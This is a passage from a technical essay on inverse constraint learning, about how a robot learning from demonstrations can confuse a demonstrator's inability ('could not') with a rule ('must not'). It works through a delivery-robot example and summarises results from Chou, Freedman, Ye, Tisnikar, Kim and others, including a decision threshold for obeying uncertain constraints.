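Confusing "could not" with "must not" causes problems when the learner acts on what it inferred. Suppose the courier's building gets a delivery robot that can climb stairs, and the robot learns the rules from recordings of the courier.

The robot might mistake an inability for a prohibition. The courier's trolley can't go down the stairs, so the robot infers that the stairs are forbidden and takes the longer corridor on every delivery.

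The robot might also mistake a prohibition for an inability. For example, the courier might carry parcels by hand and be able to climb stairs, but avoid the stairwell because a rule forbids couriers from using it. A robot that attributes every limit to the demonstrator's body, as the helper robot in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* does, will conclude that the courier can't climb stairs. If the robot can climb them itself, it will use the stairwell and break the rule.

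The third error is to learn nothing about a rule because the demonstrator could never have broken it. A courier with a trolley stays off the stairs whether or not they are forbidden, so a robot that knows about the trolley can't tell from the recordings whether there is a rule.

| Error | What the robot then does | Cost | How the error might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads inability as prohibition | Avoids a harmless route | A detour on every delivery | Someone asks why it takes the long way |
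| Reads prohibition as inability | Uses a forbidden route | A violation on every delivery | Someone sees it there |
| Learns nothing about a real rule | Uses the route, if it treats missing evidence as permission | A violation on every delivery | Someone sees it there |

The first error is the hardest to notice, because a robot that obeys a false ban never tries the stairs, so its own experience can't correct it. The error can also spread to a second robot that learns from recordings of the first. The second robot sees a machine that can climb stairs but never does, which looks like strong evidence of a ban.

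### Rules that never bind

The third error follows from the likelihood that Scobee and Sastry use. A constraint C that excludes none of the demonstrations can change their probability only by shrinking Z(C), the sum over the trajectories it allows. If C also rules out nothing else that the demonstrator could have done, Z(C) equals Z, the sum without the constraint. The demonstrations are then equally probable with and without C, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of C at the learner's prior.

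More data can't help when a rule removes none of the probability, because no number of demonstrations changes how likely the rule is. By comparison, a rule that removes 1% of the probability becomes 2.7 times as likely after 100 demonstrations.

A rule is not a binding constraint if it takes away nothing that the demonstrator could and otherwise would have done. The demonstrator may be unable to do what the rule forbids, or another rule may already prevent it. For example, if couriers may not enter the basement, a learner can't tell from their deliveries whether a further rule covers the archive inside it.

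A rule also has almost no effect on the recordings if it forbids something the expert had little reason to do. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares candidate policies with the expert's. It reasons that a policy that earns more reward than the expert's must be breaking a constraint, and that earning less suggests a policy contains no notable violation. This is reasonable for the recorded task, since the expert had no reason to choose a policy that earns less. But a rule about the kitchen may not show up in recordings of deliveries to the office, and it will matter when the robot's next errand is to the kitchen.

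In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) consider a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that carries a load of unknown weight. They represent the weight as an unknown limit on the quadrotor's controls. In the single demonstration, the squared size of the control input never exceeds 97.85. Using their method, they conclude that inputs up to 97.85 are safe and that the limit did not affect the flight, so the limit could lie anywhere from 97.85 to 100, the highest value they consider.

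Chou and colleagues treat this range as uncertain. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm instead returns a list of constraints, and it leaves out any rule that never binds, because adding one brings the predictions no closer to the data. An engineer who treats the list as complete will assume that anything not on it is allowed, even where the demonstrations gave no evidence either way.

### A learner that can do more than its demonstrator

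Suppose the building has two staircases. Anyone may use the first, but the second passes through a laboratory and is closed to deliveries. The courier's trolley can't go down either staircase.

If the robot's nominal model gives the courier the robot's own abilities, both staircases look like shortcuts that the courier refused. The robot infers that both are forbidden, and is right about the laboratory only by luck. If the nominal model includes the trolley, the robot learns nothing about either staircase. It will then use both if it treats missing evidence as permission, or neither if it treats missing evidence as a ban. In all three cases the robot gets one staircase wrong, because it treats them alike when one is open and the other is closed.

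Correcting the nominal model therefore removes the first error and exposes the third. The robot needs another source of information about the staircases, such as a sign on the laboratory door.

A learner is safer if it can do only what its demonstrator can do. If the courier couldn't take a route, this learner can't take it either, so a false ban on the route does no harm, and the learner can't break a rule about the route that it failed to discover. It can still unknowingly break rules that were irrelevant to the recorded errands.

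A more capable learner may also be able to do things that no rule covers, because people had no reason to forbid what they couldn't do. Two works on AI describe this gap in written law, though neither discusses demonstrations. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that most laws assume human capacities and limits. An action that is harmless when a person takes it may be harmful when an AI system takes it at superhuman speed or scale. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could comply with existing laws and still cause harm. Even a complete list of the demonstrator's rules would not prevent such harm.

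### How much harm does a wrong list of options do?

Freedman and colleagues measured how much worse reward learners do when they misjudge which options a demonstrator had. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

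They sort such mistakes by comparing the options the robot assumes the person has with those the person really has. Each class's letter shows whether the person really has the best option on either list (A) or the robot wrongly assumes they do (B). The number shows how the two lists overlap.

The experiments used four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. Each run started in the top-left corner and ended at a goal in the bottom-right corner or after 35 steps. Some squares contained varying amounts of lava, and the true reward combined lava, the goal and a penalty for each step. The robot was given the goal's value of 2 points, but not the values the person placed on lava and time.

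Freedman and colleagues ran 24 trials for each class. In each trial, the simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list. The robot updated its beliefs about the reward twice, once with the person's true list and once with a wrong one. The researchers then worked out the best policy under each set of beliefs and scored both policies by the true reward. Regret is the score with the true list minus the score with the wrong one. It can be negative, because a wrong list sometimes makes the robot more confident in the true reward.

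| Class | Options the robot assumes | Does the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | All of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Some of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | All of the person's, plus others | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Some of the person's, plus others | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

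The median regret was 0 in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to the robot's performance. The danger is in rare, very bad cases. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal. That single trial accounts for half of the B3 mean, so another 24 trials could easily give a very different average.

However, the reason B3 can go so badly wrong is clear. Suppose the courier can use only the yard, which takes eight moves, or a basement passage, which takes ten, and chooses the yard. The robot's list of routes omits the basement and wrongly includes the stairs and the corridor. The yard is the slowest route on that list, so the robot infers that the courier wants slow deliveries, the opposite of the truth. In B2 the list would also include the basement, and the courier's choice of the faster yard would be some evidence against a preference for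 slow routes.

Smaller mistakes can also lead to high regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot also considered a path that avoided all the lava but ended elsewhere. It assumed that the person had rejected this path, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

False constraints come from the same kind of mistake as the B classes. When the trolley blocks the stairs, the learner wrongly counts the best route as available to the courier. This is B2 if the learner includes all the courier's real routes and B3 if it omits one. Wrongly adding a route that is much worse than those the courier uses does little harm, because the learner gives it almost no probability.

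### Should the learner assume more options or fewer?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better to assume a large choice set. A choice set that includes everything the person could do rules out B3 and makes A2 more likely. They also describe A2 as tending to help, but the evidence is weak. The mean regret of −0.04 is tiny compared with the variation between trials. It is also exactly the negative of A1's mean, because swapping the robot's choice set with the person's turns every A1 case into an A2 case with the opposite regret.

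The suggestion is about rewards, but in constraint inference a longer list of options creates more false constraints. A learner that wrongly lists the stairs as open to the courier with the trolley infers one false ban, as before. Now suppose it also lists a three-move route through a locked side door. With β = 1, it predicts that the courier will use the side door on 66% of deliveries, the stairs on 24% and the corridor on 9%. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would ban the side door first and then the stairs, producing two false bans.

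A shorter list can also lead to a mistake. If the stairs are feasible but forbidden and the learner leaves them out of its nominal model, the learner has no reason to consider a ban and may use them later.

Economists have studied the same question with shoppers and commuters, and their results cast doubt on the suggestion even for rewards. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, show that adding unavailable options to people's assumed choice sets biases estimates of what they want. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose ten times among up to five options and gave an option's quality a true weight of 2.

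When everyone had all five options, the estimate was almost exactly right. When half the people lacked one option at random and the researcher assumed they had it, the estimate fell to about 1.28. It fell about as far, to 1.26, when only a tenth of the people lacked an option but that option was the one they would have liked best by far. As in the B classes, wrongly assuming that people had an option does the most harm when that option is better than the ones they did have.

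Allowing tastes to vary between people did not solve the problem. In that last case, a more flexible model estimated the average weight correctly, but it attributed differences in people's options to differences in taste. It therefore estimated large differences in taste between people whose tastes were identical.

Such differences may be common. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examined the deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays, that households chose for car insurance. It found that the choices of more than three in four households could be explained only by assuming that they had considered a limited set of options. This conclusion depends on the paper's model of how people handle risk, but it suggests that a list of everything on sale is often a poor guide to what people compared.

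For preferences, a safer approach is to use only options that a person has been seen to choose. In general, the estimate also has to allow for how the researcher selected the options. Guevara (2022) makes this point in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, correcting Crawford and colleagues' claim that any part of the true choice set gives a reliable estimate. The researcher can skip this adjustment for a list built from past choices only if the person's behaviour, their options and the features of those options have stayed the same, and there are enough past choices to show how often the person picks each option.

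But this approach can't find constraints, because a nominal model built only from routes that an obedient courier took contains nothing for a constraint to remove. A constraint learner's nominal model has to include options that no one was observed taking, even though some of them may never have been available.

### When should a learner obey a constraint that may not exist?

A learner that can't tell whether a constraint is real must still decide whether to obey it. Let q be the probability that the constraint is real, V the cost of breaking it if it is, and R the cost of obeying it if it isn't. Ignoring the constraint costs qV on average, and obeying it costs (1 − q)R. The learner should therefore obey when

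qV > (1 − q)R

or equivalently when q is above R/(V + R). If a violation costs 100 and a needless detour costs 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 0.05. The robot should then avoid a staircase even if it thinks a ban is quite unlikely.

This rule shows when the first error matters. After a few trips round the gate in the earlier example, a learner that considered all the explanations gave a ban a probability of one third, while a learner that ignored inability and ignorance was almost certain there was a ban. With V = 100 and R = 5, both should avoid the gate, so the second learner's overconfidence makes no difference. If a violation costs only 8, the first learner should use the gate, because the average cost is 2.7 for the gate and 3.3 for the detour. The overconfident learner still goes round. With q at one third, the two learners behave differently whenever a violation costs less than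 twice as much as the detour, unless it costs so little that even the overconfident learner would use the gate.

For a rule that never binds, q is the learner's starting estimate, and the recordings of the courier with the trolley don't change it. If one staircase in ten is closed to deliveries in buildings of this kind, the robot should avoid a staircase it knows nothing about, but if only one in fifty is closed, it should use that staircase.

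The number of future trips can also change the threshold. If every forbidden trip costs 100 and nobody tells the robot about the rule, the costs of both mistakes grow in proportion to the number of trips, and the threshold stays at 0.05. But if the robot has 1,000 deliveries to make and someone would correct it after its first violation, trying the stairs costs at most 100, while obeying a false ban costs 5,000. The threshold rises to 0.98, so the robot should try the stairs unless it is almost sure they are forbidden. This holds only if 100 covers the harm of one violation, which it would not if the stairs led into an operating theatre.

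### When suspected constraints add up

If the threshold is low, most of the constraints a learner obeys may be false. Suppose a robot suspects 20 independent constraints, each with a probability of 0.06, V = 100 and R = 5. It should obey them all, although about 19 probably don't exist. The expected loss is 94 if it obeys them and 120 if it ignores them.

This sum assumes that the costs of detours add up, which is often false. Suppose only three routes lead to an office, and the robot suspects a ban on each with a probability of 0.06. Avoiding any one of them costs 5 while the others are open, so a robot that considers each route separately will avoid all three. The parcel then never arrives, which might cost 50, whereas taking one route would cost only 6 on average. The learner should therefore apply the rule to complete plans, adding each plan's cost to the expected cost of the violations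 it risks.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) describe a robot in this position in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Its user asks it to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. To get there, it can dirty a carpet, or move one of two boxes and open a door. The user hasn't said whether any of this is acceptable. If the robot treats everything uncertain as forbidden, it stays safe but can't reach the switch. Their robot asks the user for permission instead.

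The same thing can happen to a robot that can't ask. Chou and colleagues consider a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations leave so many possible constraints that no movement satisfies them all. Even one constraint can be enough. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint learned from one system may leave another with no feasible policy. Treating every violation as infinitely bad leads to this problem, because V then outweighs R however small q is, and the learner has to obey every possible constraint.

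Chou and colleagues instead give each constraint that fits the demonstrations a probability, plan a path that balances cost against safety, and revise the plan when the robot discovers more. They tested this by drawing the true constraints at random from those that fitted the demonstrations. In a maze, their quadrotor reached the goal with an average control cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that obeyed every possible constraint. In the task with the unknown load, the quadrotor had too little time to satisfy every possible constraint. Their method broke 0.54 constraints on average, while an optimistic planner that avoided only what was certainly unsafe broke 9.10.

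These results show that excess caution and excess optimism can both lead to poor results, and that good probabilities help a learner avoid both. But the method had accurate probabilities in these tests, because the true constraints came from the same distribution it used for planning. A learner that had mistaken a demonstrator's inability for a rule would start with the wrong probabilities and plan around a constraint that doesn't exist.

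In the maze, their planner chose the path with the lowest ratio of cost to the probability of being safe. This makes sense when a blocked path only means turning back and trying another, but it ignores V. Suppose one path costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being allowed, and another costs 25 and is certainly allowed. The ratios are 20 and 25, so the planner takes the first path. If a violation costs 100, that path costs 60 on average, more than twice as much as the other.

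## Can a learner infer the demonstrator's abilities as well as the constraints?

A learner given an exact description of what its demonstrator can do would avoid many of the false bans described so far. This is sometimes realistic when the demonstrator is a robot, because the manufacturer publishes the limits of its motors and joints. If the demonstrator is a person, or a robot with a worn joint, the learner would have to infer the abilities as well as the constraints.

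### Inferring rules when the abilities are known

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues shows what a learner can do with complete knowledge of the demonstrator's abilities. The learner knows the cost that the demonstrator tries to minimise, the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal of each task. Given a demonstration ξ*, it considers everything the demonstrator could have done more cheaply:

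{ ξ : cost(ξ) < cost(ξ*), and ξ obeys the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal }

If the demonstrator chose the cheapest permitted trajectory, every trajectory in this set must break an unknown constraint somewhere.

The set is usually infinite, so the learner samples from it using hit-and-run sampling. It starts with one trajectory in the set, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it in the set, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the samples cover the set evenly.

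The learner then divides the space into cells and gives each cell a value of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every cell on a demonstration must have the value 0. Each trajectory that meets the demonstrator's objective better than the demonstration must contain at least one unsafe cell, so the values along it must add up to at least 1. The learner finds a set of unsafe cells that meets all these conditions by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns.

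A long trajectory is weak evidence because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore change only a short stretch of the demonstration. If the changed trajectory contains just one cell that isn't already known to be safe, that cell must be unsafe.

Several sets of unsafe cells often fit the same demonstrations. To find the cells that are certainly unsafe, the learner sets each cell to "safe" in turn and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, the cell must be unsafe.

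In a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. Four demonstrations narrowed these to 256. Adding the trajectories that outperform them left three, which differ only in whether two cells are unsafe. At least one of the two must be unsafe, but every outperforming trajectory that passes through one also passes through the other or through another possibly unsafe cell, so more demonstrations can't determine which of the three sets is correct.

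Chou and colleagues prove that this kind of uncertainty is normal, even when the learner is right about the demonstrator's abilities. To be certain that a state is unsafe, the learner must know that all the other states on some trajectory better than the demonstrated one are safe. The unsafe state is then only one time step away from a safe one. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step, the learner can be certain only about the outer half metre of a forbidden area, or only about the boundary if the learner treats movement as continuous. It can fill in the interior by assuming that neighbouring cells tend to be alike, but the result is then no longer guaranteed to be correct.

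How much the learner can find out also depends on the cost function and the dynamics. A demonstrator who minimises distance reveals nothing on a straight stretch, because no alternative is shorter. If the demonstrator's body allows only one way to get from the start to the goal, the learner has no alternative to compare it with. In favourable cases, a single demonstration is enough. Chou and colleagues' learner used one trip through hilly terrain to recover the exact limit on how steep a slope a simulated vehicle could cross.

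### A motor that is weaker than the learner thinks

Chou and colleagues give their learner the control limits and don't test what happens when those limits are wrong. To see why this matters, suppose a robot carries crates from a loading bay to a storeroom by the shortest route it can manage. The route over a ramp is 10 m long, and the shortest route round the ramp is 16 m. Climbing the ramp with a crate takes 60 newtons of thrust, but the robot's motor produces only 40, so the robot goes round the ramp even though no rule forbids it.

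If the learner has the correct limit for the motor, it finds no better trajectory than the demonstrated one and infers nothing about the ramp. If it instead assumes the motor can produce 80 newtons, the route over the ramp counts as better. Suppose the ramp fills one cell, and the robot has crossed every other cell on that route during other errands. The program then has no solution in which the ramp is safe, so the learner classes the ramp as certainly unsafe, although this conclusion depends on the motor figure being correct.

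Allowing for an inefficient demonstrator gives a little protection. If a demonstration may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best permitted trajectory, the learner treats as unsafe only those alternatives that cost less than cost(ξ*)/(1 + δ). The route over the ramp costs 62.5% as much as the demonstration, so δ would have to be at least 0.6 to prevent the mistake. In an experiment with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated every alternative that cost less than 90% of the demonstration as certainly unsafe, and the ramp route would still fall below that threshold.

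A later errand might expose the error. If the robot crosses the ramp without a crate, which takes only 30 newtons, then the ramp must be safe, and no set of unsafe cells fits all the data. Chou and colleagues resolve such conflicts by dropping the trajectory assumed to be unsafe that caused them. They introduced this rule for errors from dividing continuous movement into cells, but it would also remove the false constraint on the ramp. It would be better to doubt the 80-newton figure, because the same mistake may have produced false constraints in places the robot hasn't revisited.

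If the learner instead underestimates the motor, it considers fewer trajectories that would have been better than the demonstration. The robot could have followed all of them, so whatever the learner concludes with certainty is still correct. But it may miss a real rule, because it never considers routes that need a stronger motor than it assumes.

A cautious learner could therefore set the limit at the greatest thrust it has seen the robot use. The learner can then still consider routes the robot never took, which it couldn't do if it allowed only the routes it had observed. This works only if an ability the robot shows in one place is also available in another.

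### Inferring a robot's limits from its partner

Ye and colleagues, whose helper robot watches an impaired robot and an unimpaired partner carry an object, simulated three versions of the problem.

In the simplest setting, two agents push the ends of a rod across a flat floor, and one can push only in a limited range of directions. In another, two robot arms with fixed bases hold the ends of a beam, and one arm has up to two restrictions on how far or how fast its joints can turn. In the most complex, the arms have moving bases, and the impaired robot may also be unable to drive in some directions.

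The learner has a list of candidate limits for each version. For each candidate, it predicts what both robots would do, treating each as Boltzmann-rational and averaging the value of each action over what the other robot is likely to do. It assigns zero probability to actions the candidate rules out. Because each robot's best action depends on the other's, the learner recalculates the two predictions in turn several times. It then multiplies the probabilities of all the actions both robots took and gives more weight to candidates that make the recording more likely.

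Suppose at one moment the impaired robot keeps its end of the beam low, and its partner lowers the other end to match. If the impaired robot could have lifted its end, the model gives a 40% chance that it would keep it low and a 10% chance that the partner would lower the other end. If it couldn't, the chances are 100% and 70%. The impaired robot's action alone favours a limit by 2.5 to 1, and including the partner's action raises the odds to 17.5 to 1.

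Making these predictions for every candidate at every moment takes too much computation in the larger problems. Ye and colleagues therefore train neural networks to estimate the scores, using simulated teams with known limits.

The table gives the average error, which is the share of entries the learner got wrong in its description of the impaired robot's limits. It also gives the success rate when the learner took the unimpaired partner's place on new tasks with obstacles, after watching eight demonstrations.

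| Version | Candidate limits | Error after 1 demonstration (impaired robot only / both robots) | Error after 8 demonstrations (impaired robot only / both robots) | Success with inferred limits | Success with true limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 2,665 | 0.104 / 0.058 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Fixed arms | 172 | 0.068 / 0.031 | 0.043 / 0.019 | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Moving arms | 475 | 0.201 / 0.190 | 0.042 / 0.009 | 63.0% | 70.4% |

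When the learner watched the partner, its error for the fixed arms fell by roughly half, however many demonstrations it saw. Watching the partner helped with the rod only when the learner saw one or two demonstrations. With four or eight, the impaired robot's own movements were enough.

The errors for the fixed arms are larger than they look. The description has 18 entries, one for each possible restriction, and the three test cases contain four real restrictions in total. A learner that always reported a healthy robot would get 4 of the 54 entries wrong, an error of only 0.074. An error of 0.019 means one wrong entry across all three cases.

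The inferred limits were still good enough to act on. Each success rate comes from 27 trials, and with the true limits the planner succeeded in one more trial with the rod, one more with the fixed arms and two more with the moving arms. These differences are too small to measure reliably. Without any information from the demonstrations, the same planner succeeded in 51.9% of trials with the rod, none with the fixed arms and 25.9% with the moving arms. Most of the remaining failures with the moving arms would probably have happened anyway, because the planner also failed in 8 of 27 trials when it knew the true limits.

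The conditions were favourable, however. Ye and colleagues generated the demonstrations from the same model of choice that the learner used to interpret them, and the true limit always matched one of the candidates exactly or very closely. The learner also knew the robots' goals and could observe everything they did. Ye and colleagues describe these assumptions as a first step and mention teams of people and robots as a possible extension.

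### Inferring people's abilities

Related research shows that people are harder to model. *Probabilistic Inference of Human Capabilities from Passive Observations* (Tisnikar, Canal and Leonetti, 2024) proposes guessing a person's physical limits, simulating how someone with those limits would behave, and comparing the result with the recorded behaviour. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot that works with one partner on a series of tasks.

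The 2026 method describes a partner by a list of abilities, each present or absent, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. The robot draws 500 random combinations of abilities and plans the joint task for each one. It keeps the combinations whose planned trajectory closely resembles what the team did. If more than half of these include an ability, the robot concludes that its partner has it.

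In a simulated flat, a robot could infer almost perfectly, within five tasks, which of 20 abilities a person had. One of the simulated people could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and the living room. But the robot would have reached the same estimate for someone who obeyed a house rule against leaving things in those rooms.

The researchers also collected 225 recordings from 15 people who played Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a computer partner. People seldom followed the single plan the method predicted, so it often failed, rejecting nearly every combination of abilities, including correct ones. An improved version compares the recording with up to 50 plans for each combination and keeps the combination if any plan is close to the recording. This reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.29 for players who couldn't handle vegetables, from 0.75 to 0.39 for those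 who couldn't chop or deliver, and from 0.46 to 0.27 for those who couldn't handle plates or deliver.

The improvement is large, but the estimates are still poor. Players who couldn't handle vegetables lacked three of the game's ten abilities, as did players who couldn't handle plates or deliver. Assuming that these players could do everything would have given an error of 0.30, about the same as the improved method's. When Ye and colleagues tried the improved method on their fixed arms, its error was 0.074 regardless of the number of demonstrations, the same error a robot would get by never reporting a limit. They had to adapt the method to joint limits, which it wasn't designed for, so that comparison may understate how well it works.

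The players' limits in the cooking game weren't physical either. The researchers assigned them, and the screen showed each player a list of restricted actions. A player who reads that tomatoes are restricted may never test whether the game would let them pick one up. The study measures how well a learner can recover such a list from behaviour. It can't show that the learner has found an inability rather than a rule, because players would probably have behaved much the same way if the screen had called the list "forbidden actions".

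A learner may learn more about a person's abilities by working with them than by watching them. In *Online Human Capability Estimation Through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction*, Sun, Cohn and Leonetti (2023) study a robot that shares a task with a person who may not be fully able-bodied and adapts its level of support to them.

### Running one method after the other

Chou and colleagues take the demonstrator's abilities as known and infer the rules. Ye and colleagues, and Tisnikar and colleagues in 2026, infer abilities in tasks with no unknown rules. None of these three papers tests a demonstrator who has both an unknown limit and an unknown rule to obey. Ye and colleagues compare their work with ten earlier works, including methods for inferring rules and for inferring abilities, but the six features they compare don't include whether a method can separate the two.

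A learner can't infer both the demonstrator's abilities and the constraints by running one method and then the other on the same recordings. For example, this fails for the robot that goes round the ramp if the learner knows neither the motor's thrust nor whether a rule forbids the ramp.

If the learner infers abilities first, it finds that a demonstrator with 80 newtons of thrust would go over the ramp and one with 40 would take the detour. It concludes that the motor is weak. When it then looks for rules, it finds no better trajectory that a weak motor could manage, so it reports no rule.

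If the learner infers rules first, it has to assume how much force the motor can produce. If it assumes 80 newtons, it concludes that the ramp is unsafe. When it then infers abilities, it finds no evidence of a weak motor, because with the ramp ruled out, the demonstrator would take the detour whether its motor produced 40 newtons or 80. Whichever inference runs first accounts for the whole detour and leaves nothing for the other to explain.

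The learner could instead infer abilities and rules together, giving a starting probability to each combination of the two and updating them all at once. This avoids an arbitrary choice of which to infer first. But behaviour depends only on which actions are both possible and permitted, so when two combinations leave the demonstrator the same actions, their relative probability stays where it started.

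Starting probabilities can sometimes help a learner distinguish a demonstrator's limits from the rules it follows. Suppose a robot arm never reaches for any of six high shelves, although reaching for each one would have saved time. One weak shoulder joint would explain all six omissions, and so would six separate bans. If the weak joint and each ban have a starting probability of 0.1, and the bans are independent, the weak joint is favoured by 0.1 to 0.1^6, or 100,000 to 1. But a single rule against reaching above head height would also explain all six. If that rule has a starting probability of 0.1 too, it is exactly as likely as the weak joint. Considering both causes together helps only where limits and rules would leave different patterns of missing actions.

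Tisnikar and colleagues suggest that future work infer abilities and preferences together. This would come close to inferring rules, since a learner can treat a rule as a very strong preference. It would probably work best for weak preferences. Someone who slightly dislikes washing up will still do it when their partner is busy, which shows they can. A preference strong enough to act as a strict rule allows no such exceptions, so the learner wouldn't get this evidence of ability.

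### What the learner can do is a different question

Researchers in imitation learning, where a learner copies behaviour without inferring rules, have developed ways to measure whether a demonstration is feasible. But these methods measure what the learner can do rather than what the demonstrator could have done.

In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot arm with seven joints that puts a book on a shelf. In some demonstrations the arm goes over the books already there, and in others it goes round them. An arm with only three working joints can copy the movements over the top, but it may hit the books if it tries to copy the others. The learner should therefore ignore the demonstrations it can't follow.

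To find these, Cao and colleagues train the learner to follow each demonstration as closely as its own body allows. They then add up the distances D between the learner's states and the demonstrated ones, counting later steps less, and usually give the demonstration a weight of

w = e^(−(D − D_min)/σ)

D_min is the smallest total among the demonstrations, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the total rises. With σ = 1, the demonstration the learner can follow best has a weight of 1, and one whose total is 2 higher has a weight of about 0.14. The learner copies demonstrations with higher weights more often.

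In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) estimate feasibility by training a model to reconstruct movements the robot has made. If the model reconstructs a demonstrated movement badly, the movement is unlike anything the robot has done, so it gets a low weight. As the robot gains experience, more of the demonstrations become usable. In one simulated test, where half of the demonstrations were too fast for the learner, this weighting raised the success rate from 15% to 90%.

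These weights apply only to the demonstrator's recorded movements, but a constraint learner needs to explain why the demonstrator didn't make other movements. A delivery robot with an 80-newton motor can determine that it could both copy the 16 m detour and climb the ramp. Neither fact shows whether the robot with the crates could have climbed the ramp.

A learner that estimates its own abilities from experience can even mistake a rule for an inability. In the test by Takebayashi and colleagues, the learner could command a speed above its limit, but doing so immediately ended the run. An engineer might end training runs in the same way to teach a robot to obey a legal speed limit. In either case, the learner would gain little experience of higher speeds, so the model would reconstruct them badly and class them as infeasible.

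The learner could apply Cao and colleagues' score to the demonstrator's body to measure how well the demonstrator could follow the route over the ramp. It would simulate the robot with the crates, train the simulated robot to follow that route as closely as possible, and see how far it gets. But an accurate simulation needs the motor's true thrust, which the learner doesn't know.

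## Which further observations would tell the two apart?

The easiest evidence to add is more demonstrations, such as recordings of the same courier on other errands, which help test one of the rival explanations. A courier who delivers only to the office may never cut through the kitchen because the office lies the other way. If the courier also delivers to the canteen, and the kitchen is the quickest way there, the learner can tell whether the courier was avoiding the kitchen or just had no use for it.

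Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) developed the algorithm that Qadri and colleagues later analysed, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. The algorithm takes the reward for each task as input and assumes that all the tasks share the same dynamics and constraints. It then searches for one constraint that explains the demonstrations of every task together.

One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that differed in where the robot started and finished. A network trained on a single task marked 15 of the maze's 64 open squares as walls, which would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Combining ten separately trained networks did not help. Averaging their outputs left 16 false walls, and counting every square that any of them marked as a wall gave 33. A single network trained on all ten tasks marked no open square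 as a wall.

The robot could walk through the walls in this maze but was penalized for each step inside one, so every wall was a prohibition. If the walls had been solid for the demonstrator and permeable only in the learner's simulator, the demonstrator would still have gone around them on all ten tasks, and the learner would have inferred the same constraint. A new errand changes the reward but not what the courier can do or what the rules forbid, so "could not" and "must not" predict the same trips however many errands the learner observes.

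Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which demonstrations determine the constraint completely. The learner needs as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and none may be a mixture of the others. For a building with 20 positions and four moves in each, that means 80 policies. The constraint must also reduce the expert's reward in every task. Kim and colleagues consider these requirements impractical. Even this condition assumes that the learner knows which policies the expert could have carried out.

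### Two robots at two sites

Different demonstrators and different sites can provide what different errands can't. Suppose a hospital and a warehouse have gates of the same design. The hospital forbids delivery robots to use its gates, and the warehouse allows it. One robot is strong enough to open the gates and the other is too weak. Both know about the gates, which are always the quickest route. The learner knows neither the rules nor the robots' strength, and sees this:

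| | Hospital | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Strong robot | Goes round | Goes through |
| Weak robot | Goes round | Goes round |

The strong robot's trip through the warehouse gate shows that the robot can open such gates and that the warehouse allows their use. Weakness can't explain why the same robot goes round the gate at the hospital, so the hospital must have a rule against using it. Since the learner knows that the warehouse allows use of the gate, it can attribute the weak robot's detour there to weakness. The weak robot's trips at the hospital don't help distinguish weakness from a rule, because either would have made it go round.

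Let a be 1 for a robot that can open gates and 0 for one that can't, and let p be 1 for a site that allows it and 0 for one that doesn't. A robot goes through the gate exactly when a × p = 1. Two robots and two sites give 16 combinations. Seven produce no trips, and each of the other nine produces its own pattern. So once both robots have been observed at both sites, a pattern with at least one trip determines both rules and both abilities.

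If every robot is too weak for the direct route, the learner could record them at fifty sites and still learn nothing about any site's rule. It could also become overconfident that a site has a ban if it treats the robots as independent. Suppose ten robots all go round at one site, and the learner starts with a 0.1 probability of a ban and a 0.1 probability that any given robot is too weak. If the robots are treated as independent, ten weak ones are so unlikely that the odds favour a ban by about a billion to one. But if all ten have the same model of motor, one weak design explains every detour, and the odds are roughly even.

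The design takes little effort when the right recordings already exist, but an able demonstrator has to work at both sites. It also assumes that a robot has the same abilities at both sites and that a site's rule applies to every robot there. If the hospital's gates are heavier, the strong robot may be too weak to open them. If the robot's map leaves out the hospital gate, the robot won't use it, and the learner will wrongly infer that a rule forbids it.

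### Combining constraints from several bodies

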